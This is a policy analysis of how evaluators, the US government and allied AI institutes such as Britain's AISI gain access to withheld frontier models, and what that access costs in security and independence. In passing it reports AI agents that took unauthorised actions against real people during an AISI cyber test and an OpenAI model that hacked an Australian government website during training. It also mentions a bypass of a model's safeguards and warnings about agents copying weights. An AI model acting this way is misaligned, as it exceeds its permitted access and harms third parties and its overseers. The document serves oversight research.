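Accenture is an exception. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it, and Accenture fails that test. Faculty could still report honestly, but readers would have good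 reason to trust the same report more if it came from METR.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the developer still decides whom to invite back. Transluce hopes for wider access next year, and a harsh report could put that at risk. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate reasons to reject someone, but outsiders could not easily tell if OpenAI used them to exclude a critic. Transluce's promise to publish its refused requests for access partly addresses this problem, but it would help more if it also covered employees OpenAI rejects.

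Evaluators also rely on the developer's staff to explain the records and point out what is missing. OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio does not give OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, so the dismissals are weak evidence about the company's motives, but they could still make the remaining staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

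Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but they consider the top two not yet feasible. Embedding evaluators could therefore raise an audit to the second level at most for now. METR's terms at Anthropic look like a serious attempt to reach that level. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because their depth varies so much between assessors.

### Compared with one more employee

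Embedded evaluators add very little exposure through their accounts. In the earlier example of a developer with 3,000 employees and a 70% yearly chance of a compromise, six evaluators with equally secure accounts would raise that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Embedded evaluators may be less of a security risk than remote ones. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the researchers' devices stayed in the building, so no laptop could be stolen from a hotel and no transcripts were kept on another organisation's servers. Embedding is also the only form of vetted access that would work in a sealed facility, because an evaluator inside needs no outside connection to the model.

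The knowledge evaluators gain is a bigger concern than their access to company systems. Most employees see one part of the company's work, while someone assessing its risks reads across many teams and gathers the worst findings in one place. The 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring would have helped an attacker until OpenAI fixed the flaws. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

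Evaluators may also carry know-how between rivals, as Charnock and colleagues warned. An engineer who leaves for a competitor takes her knowledge there once, but METR now has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI and could pass on knowledge repeatedly. METR could assign separate staff to each developer and forbid them to discuss what they see. But that would give up much of the benefit Apollo claims for outside specialists, which is that looking for scheming in one company's models makes them better at finding it in another's.

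## Access by the developer's own government

Outside evaluators need a developer's invitation to test withheld models. The US government also tests them by agreement, but it can order a company to cut off other users, as it did in June 2026.

### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, has done most of this testing. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

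The agreements let CAISI, which is part of NIST, test models before release and keep assessing them afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements support tests on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST doesn't mention activations or weights, so it is unclear whether a classified test runs on a copy of the model in a government facility or over a connection to the developer's servers.

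Outsiders learn little from these tests. NIST describes an exchange of information between developers and the government and does not promise public reports. CAISI did publish some, but in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and still had no permanent head. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press about a new arrangement for its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some hope this will bring more money, while critics fear that the White House will alter or mute unwelcome findings.

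CAISI's access is therefore useful mainly to the government and the developers. An independent researcher cannot check or build on tests she cannot read.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave the security agencies a larger role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability. The Treasury, the signals intelligence agency NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set the threshold. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it. A model that deceives its users or helps with biological weapons would not qualify on those grounds alone.

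A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Under this wording, the government gets access before the vetted users as well as the public, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If a company keeps a model entirely for its own staff, the 30 days may never begin, although the company can still ask whether a model under development would be covered.

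A May draft had included a request for at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). R&D World cited a median of 49 days between a leading laboratory's frontier releases, so a 90-day review would often have taken longer than the gap between releases.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. It provides for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use. It also lets developers and the government select the trusted partners together.

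The order does not specify who runs the tests during the 30 days. *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) notes that the order gives CAISI no role, although the head of NIST takes part in the consultations. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had been instructed to take down its May announcement while the White House worked on the order.

The government also wants to use the models for cyber defence. The order directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse is to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches.

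### From testing to choosing users

On 12 June at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for all its customers, which it said was the only way to ensure compliance.

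The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took Mythos 5 away from the American defenders Anthropic had vetted, presumably because the company could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm's note to clients, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

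The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Restricting access by nationality is a strange response to that problem, since an American could use the same method. The Commerce Department probably did so because it was using export controls, which govern what foreigners may receive.

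On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations (roughly 100, according to Quartz, 2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials cared more about knowing who the users were than about the safeguards.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day, also under restrictions. Only about 20 companies could use it, and the government had approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve individual customers.

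OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which suggests that officials received a list of users but did not choose them. But an Associated Press story published by the Los Angeles Times also described the customers as approved. TechCentral reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", a complaint that would make little sense if officials had only received a list.

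Both restrictions were short. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House lifted the export limits on both Anthropic models after the company agreed to add guardrails against misuse of Fable's hacking abilities. Fable probably returned around the start of July, since ASCII.jp counted 15 days between its public release and the mid-July preview of Kimi K3. Quartz still described Fable as restricted on 20 July, but that was probably out of date. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, 13 days after its limited launch.

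A week later, CNBC reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House was taking over the choice of users for new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays CNBC's account that, under a programme called Gold Eagle, companies would need the government's agreement before they brought partners into a launch, including through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A White House official denied this and told reporters that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

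The denial and the report may both be partly true. A company can be legally free to refuse a request and still find it hard to do so two weeks after the government shut down a rival's best models. A source told Axios in August that cooperation depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But CNBC's broader claim does not fit well with the programmes' later published rules, which give the government a role only in Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

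| How the government acts | Can the company refuse? | What the government gains | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Tests before and after release, often without safeguards | That tests take place, but few results |
| June order | Yes | Up to 30 days' early access and a say in choosing partners | The order, but not the threshold |
| Export-control directive | No | Power to cut off foreign users | Mainly Anthropic's account |
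| Request to OpenAI | Formally, yes | A say over the first customers | The number of customers, but not their names at launch |

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and discussed it with companies at the White House, but did not publish it. The order had classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

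Outsiders know about the government's AI rulebook only through people briefed on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. This scope seems broader than the order's focus on hacking. Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. Reviewing a model at this stage is suitable for testing what users will receive, but it would miss dangers that arise during training. Apollo Research cites those dangers as its reason for working inside developers.

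In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still listed who reviews the models as an unanswered question. The government had not published the framework by 13 October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" licensing and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Officials have since turned to the companies' own controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that signatories of the White House accord agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. These deadlines do not settle how the government will choose users or what it will publish about its own tests.

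### The case for government access

A government can know things about threats that a company cannot. Its intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to attack a power grid, which tools they have and where they are stuck. Officials could then recognise when a modest new ability in a model would give one of those groups what it still needs for an attack. The testing of Claude by cleared nuclear specialists shows that this can work, since they produced a list of warning signs that Anthropic could not have written itself.

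Early access also lets the government repair its own systems first. If a model can find a flaw in software that federal agencies use, criminals may find the same flaw once they have a similar model. A month's lead could be enough time to install urgent patches, but not to replace old systems. The order calls for the same help to reach hospitals, banks and utilities that have few security staff.

The companies are open to some government oversight. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea". Anthropic, while disputing the June directive, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set out in law. The companies dispute how officials reach such decisions and how far the decisions should extend to individual customers.

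### The case against officials choosing users

OpenAI objected that approval by officials keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber-defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI also loses sales while it waits, but its objection holds for safety research. Officials selecting users to protect infrastructure have little reason to include a university group that studies deception in language models. A foreign group would be even less likely to get access, and under the June directive no vetting could have restored it.

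Security experts also doubted the reason for that directive. Anthropic said the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow method, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

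Anthropic and Amazon, its main cloud supplier and an investor, both had a stake in the answer. Officials may also have had secret evidence that Stamos did not see. But the government published nothing in response to the criticism and lifted the order within weeks. Based on the public evidence, the shutdown looks out of proportion to the flaw.

Secrecy makes it hard to rule out other motives. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a security risk after the company raised ethical concerns about AI in war, and Trump had told agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic was suing the government over this when the directive arrived. OpenAI's treatment two weeks later suggests that officials were not simply punishing Anthropic, though they sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told reporters that oversight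 belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Giving the decision to the NSA creates a further conflict, because the agency both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. Another law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, predicts that agencies will assess how AI affects both offensive and defensive capabilities. A team that tests how well a model finds software flaws ends up with a list of them. Defenders want the software's makers to fix the flaws, but a spy agency may prefer to keep some secret for its own use.

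The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years and built an attack tool on it. Hackers stole the tool and published it in 2017, and others then used it in the WannaCry ransomware attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A model that finds thousands of flaws would force the agency to choose between disclosing and exploiting flaws far more often. Because the order provides for conditions on use, a developer could in principle allow testing and forbid offensive operations. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether any company has secured such a limit.

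### What government use adds to exposure

Each agency that uses a withheld model adds networks, staff and contractors through which someone could steal or misuse it. Classified networks are usually better protected than a company's, with cleared staff and no ordinary internet connection. They are also major targets for foreign spies, and insiders such as Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira have taken secrets from them. If the government holds a copy of the weights, one break-in to its network could do more harm than many stolen accounts elsewhere.

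According to Nolan, models under review are to be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited access for employees, which she takes to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a review could lower the total risk while it lasts. In the earlier example of a developer with 3,000 employees, the 70% yearly chance of a compromised account is about 9% over 30 days. A single government site with a yearly risk of 0.1% would add less than 0.01% over the same period. These figures are illustrative, and locking out all staff would also stop the developer's safety researchers from studying the model.

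Wider use by hospitals, banks and utilities would add much more danger, for the same reason that a large programme for defenders does. Offering them a product like Claude Security, instead of letting them send the model open-ended queries, would reduce it.

Government testers can also cause harm by accident, as AISI did in the cyber test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Nolan reports that AISI had given two models internet access and switched off important cyber filters, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

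In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. The agencies recommend giving AI agents as little access as possible, allowing only approved network connections and being able to shut an agent down quickly. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also warn specifically about agents copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI drew on its own experience of secure testing to write the practices. That experience is a good sign for CAISI's own tests, but nobody has to follow the practices, and the other agencies that use withheld models may have less experience.

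## Sharing withheld models with allied governments' AI institutes

American companies own the leading withheld models, so other governments need the developer's consent to test them, and sometimes the US government's as well. A developer can agree to give a foreign institute access, or the developer's home government can include the institute in its own tests. A foreign government can also require access by law, as the European Union has done, while Britain relies on agreements.

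### Britain's agreements

The major developers give AISI their models before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express. When the institute took its present name in February 2025, Anthropic promised to "continue to work closely" with it on evaluating AI capabilities (DSIT, 2025). AISI has since agreed to a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

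Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel companies to share anything, including models, and that only new legislation could change this.

AISI mostly receives query access, often with safeguards off, as in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. A company can also limit how much of a model's output AISI sees. For example, when AISI studied how models cheat, it lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

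For a time AISI also worked through the American government. In April 2024 the two countries agreed to run joint tests and explore staff exchanges. That August the US institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it planned to work with AISI on feedback to the companies. The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' biological, hacking and programming abilities, so readers could compare two sets of findings on the same model. Both models were about to go on sale, so sharing them was an easier decision than sharing a model the developer meant to withhold.

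### The dispute of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 only to a set of American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. In the same letter, quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release; Britain had therefore lost access to only one company's model.

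On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

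If so, the policy did not always exclude Britain, because AISI had tested Astra in time. When American agencies must go first, whether a foreign institute can also test a model before launch depends on how long the agencies take and when the company wants to launch. The reports mention no time limit.

It is also unclear whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and foreign partners, so officials were evidently involved. But the company declined to comment on Politico's report, and Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

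On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. His written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), describes weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access", wording that does not acknowledge any loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

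Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and The Telegraph's. AISI's wait was about 40 days counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, and the public does not know when, or whether, AISI got that model.

The announcement was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Better evidence came in November, when AISI was among the outside testers of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In December, AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested with the cyber safeguards disabled. Infosecurity Magazine does not specify whether that test took place before release, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both sharing strong models with AISI again.

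The terms remain unpublished, so American agencies may still test models before Britain's AISI does. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October budget gives the institute an extra £120 million. The money will pay for more testers and computing power, but it gives AISI no new right of access to models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the AI Security Institute (AISI) should depend less on early access, for instance by helping British testing companies grow and by researching ways to verify claims about AI. These are sensible precautions, but they could not fully replace early access. AISI researchers found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If AISI could study only open models, it would learn about new dangers at least that long after the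 closed models were released.

### The European Union's legal power

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a serious risk across the Union, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents the office has requested are not enough. The office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

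Unlike Britain, the EU therefore does not depend on goodwill, but Article 92 was written for models on the European market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before selling them. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff, or offers it only to American organisations, can probably stay outside the AI Office's authority. The Act also does not provide for routine government testing before release, which AISI gets by agreement.

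Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sold to the public, but the two share an underlying model. If Fable 5.1 was on sale in Europe, the AI Office could argue that the model was already on the market and that the Office's power therefore also covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could answer that it had never supplied Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Europe. The Act's wording does not clearly settle the question.

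A legal demand for access could also conflict with the law in a developer's home country. If the US government forbade a company to give foreigners access and the EU fined it for refusing, the company would have to break one side's rules or withdraw the model from Europe. It might well withdraw a model that earns little there. A similar British law would have the same weakness, and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. A legal right to access is therefore less useful for withheld models than for models that companies badly want to sell.

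### Other allies

According to De Zoete's letter, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 in September, which would include the institutes of Japan, Canada and Australia. Japan's institute had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, but such a memorandum does not guarantee access to any model. Singapore's institute has tested a Google model in a secure enclave, but that model was already public.

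In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that dates from 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, they will share more information about frontier models. Sensitive reports will go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Under the announcement, Canada is promised information about withheld models but not accounts to use them. The two countries are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

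The June directive initially barred Australia's government security agencies from using Mythos, and also covered Australians working on AI in the United States. Representative Lori Trahan argues that the administration was wrong to keep the model from Five Eyes partners, because America relies on those relationships. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* also quotes David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, who wants Australia to be first in line for access but understands why American companies and officials are careful with such powerful tools.

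India is outside the Five Eyes, but by November its national cyber-response agency, CERT-In, had access to Mythos and was running small, controlled experiments only. *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, in The Indian Express, cites an official who said CERT-In did not want to send large amounts of sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. The developer worries about what a foreign agency might learn from the model, but the agency also worries about what its prompts might reveal to a foreign company. A testing institute can use invented networks, as AISI does, but an agency that wants to repair real systems has to show the model real code.

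Private companies abroad can also get access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that an email provider in Jaipur announced its access on 21 November. The company did not disclose which tier it had joined or which of its more than 3,500 employees could use the model. Anthropic's programmes thus give access to some foreign companies that look for flaws in their own software, while a foreign institute that wants to study the model itself still has to negotiate.

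### Remote queries and export law

American export rules were written mainly for things that cross a border. Sending software or controlled technical information abroad counts as an export. Showing such information to a foreigner inside the United States also counts, and lawyers call this a "deemed export".

US export controls apply easily to a file of model weights. If Anthropic sent a copy to London, it would be exporting an item, and officials could require a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a control specifically for the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

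Remote use is harder to classify, because only prompts and answers cross the border. In earlier guidance on cloud services, the Commerce Department said that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server without downloading it has generally not received an export of that software. But if a model explained controlled weapons technology to a British official, that explanation could be an export even though the model stayed in the United States.

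On that reading, most of AISI's queries would need no licence. The June directive departed from it by barring foreign nationals from using two models at all. The government published no legal reasoning, so it is hard to know whether a court would have upheld the order. Anthropic complied at once, so in practice Commerce can stop a foreign institute's queries within hours, whether or not the older guidance would allow them. The White House's request in September succeeded, apparently without an export order.

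Treating query access and copies of the weights alike makes little sense for security. If relations worsened or a British network proved insecure, a developer could close AISI's account the same day, but a copy of the weights would remain in London. The export rules already contain a licence exception for some shipments to allied governments. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for queries by named institutes and keep stricter rules for weights.

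### Reasons to share

A second institute may catch what the first one misses. Suppose CAISI and AISI each have a 30% chance of overlooking a dangerous ability. If their mistakes were independent, both would overlook it 9% of the time. In practice the chance would be higher, because the two share some methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that testers in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a bug in it could mislead all the testers who use it.

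Britain would also add a lot of testing capacity. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists and a far larger budget than CAISI. If a developer can give testers only a few weeks, excluding AISI means fewer tests get done.

Allies also have networks to defend. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. An American agency that learned of such flaws early could protect its own sites, but British hospitals would remain exposed until someone told them. The US government could pass on the warning, but an ally with its own access can also search the software it depends on most, which American testers may never examine. The British government has used frontier AI on its own code in two pilots, which found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.

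AI models can harm foreign countries that had no chance to test them. In 2026, an OpenAI model in training broke into an Australian government website for health statistics. Australia's institute could not have prevented this by testing the finished model, so the incident supports telling allies early about dangerous behaviour more than it supports giving them access just before a launch.

### Reasons to hold back

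Every institute with access is another target for foreign spies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain. Assuming each institute has a 1% chance per year of having an account compromised, admitting all eleven would create about a 10% chance per year of at least one compromise. A developer might therefore reasonably accept one or two foreign institutes and refuse the rest.

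The White House's stated reason was that allies might learn of weaknesses in American systems before anyone had fixed them. AISI tests models mainly on simulated networks, which reduces this danger, but a model that can break into a realistic simulation can probably find flaws in the real software American agencies run. The danger is greatest in the first days and falls as agencies install patches, so it is a better reason for a delay than for a ban.

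Another reason for wanting a head start may be offensive hacking. The Indian Express cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for "offensive cyber operations". An agency that hopes to exploit a flaw has reason to keep the model from anyone who might find and report that flaw, including a friendly government. No official has given this as a reason for the September request.

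Sharing also costs the US government some control over what the public learns. AISI reports to British ministers, and it published its results on Mythos Preview while the model was still withheld. American officials may see this as a drawback, particularly if a finding embarrasses a company or the administration. For everyone else, it is one of the main benefits of sharing, because CAISI publishes so little.

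The security case against sharing with Britain is not very strong. AISI can run its tests without the weights, and its staff add few accounts to the thousands that companies may hold through the cyber-defence programmes. AISI's accounts are more dangerous than most of these because they can come without safeguards, but developers already trust METR and other private testers with similar versions of their models.

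### Ways to share less

Governments do not have to choose between full early access and none. The arrangements below could also work together.

| Arrangement | What the ally can do | Added exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government first, then the ally after a fixed delay | Run its own tests | An extra set of accounts and files, but later | A long delay leaves no time before release |
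| Joint team in the home country | Help design and run one set of tests | A few people, on the home government's systems | The host controls what they may take home |
| Queries on the developer's servers, with transcripts kept there | Run its own tests | Accounts, but few stored files | The developer can see the questions and cut off access |
| Results shared without access | Read and question the findings | Only the reports | The ally cannot repeat or extend a test |

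A fixed delay directly addresses the American concern, but its length matters. Under the June executive order, the US government can have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If AISI started after the full 30 days and took the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend for an ordinary evaluation, the two reviews would take 58 days. At the pace of releases in 2026, the company would often have a newer model before AISI finished evaluating the old one.

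If American agencies had a ten-day head start and the two reviews then overlapped, AISI would finish in 38 days. Ten days would be enough for many urgent repairs. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said that a central monitoring service had cut the time the British government takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. The head start should also begin when the US government receives the model, because otherwise a slow handover could use up the ally's time.

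Joint teams add the least exposure of any arrangement that lets an ally take part in the testing. A British specialist working at CAISI would use American computers and could suggest tests that her hosts had not considered. But she would be a foreign national, so an order like the June directive would shut her out unless it made an exception. She would also need her hosts' permission to report anything to London, and without it, Britain would learn little from lending her. Joint teams therefore suit work on shared problems, such as a model's knowledge of biological weapons, better than checking whether the American review was sound.

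AISI already has something close to query access on the developer's servers. The developer could reduce the exposure further by storing the transcripts itself and letting AISI's staff read them remotely. AISI would then need the developer's permission to reanalyse its own results, and the developer would see AISI's secret questions, unless the test ran in a secure enclave. This would probably be acceptable for hacking tests, where the transcripts are dangerous and AISI can build new test networks. It would work poorly for a fixed set of questions that AISI wants to reuse on later models.

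Sharing only results takes the fewest resources and is the easiest option to extend to many countries. A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that Britain would share AISI's research with its allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A country that receives only results learns what the model managed to do, but it cannot rerun failed tests with better prompts or a larger budget. Britain could make its reports more useful by including the budgets, prompts and software settings, and by running a few extra tests at an ally's request.

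For most countries, it seems best for one or two institutes with strong security and experienced testers to query the model after a short, fixed delay and share detailed results with the others. Britain has begun to offer itself for this role. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). What AISI can share depends partly on the developers. If its agreements contain confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors, it would need a company's permission before showing another government what a withheld model had done.
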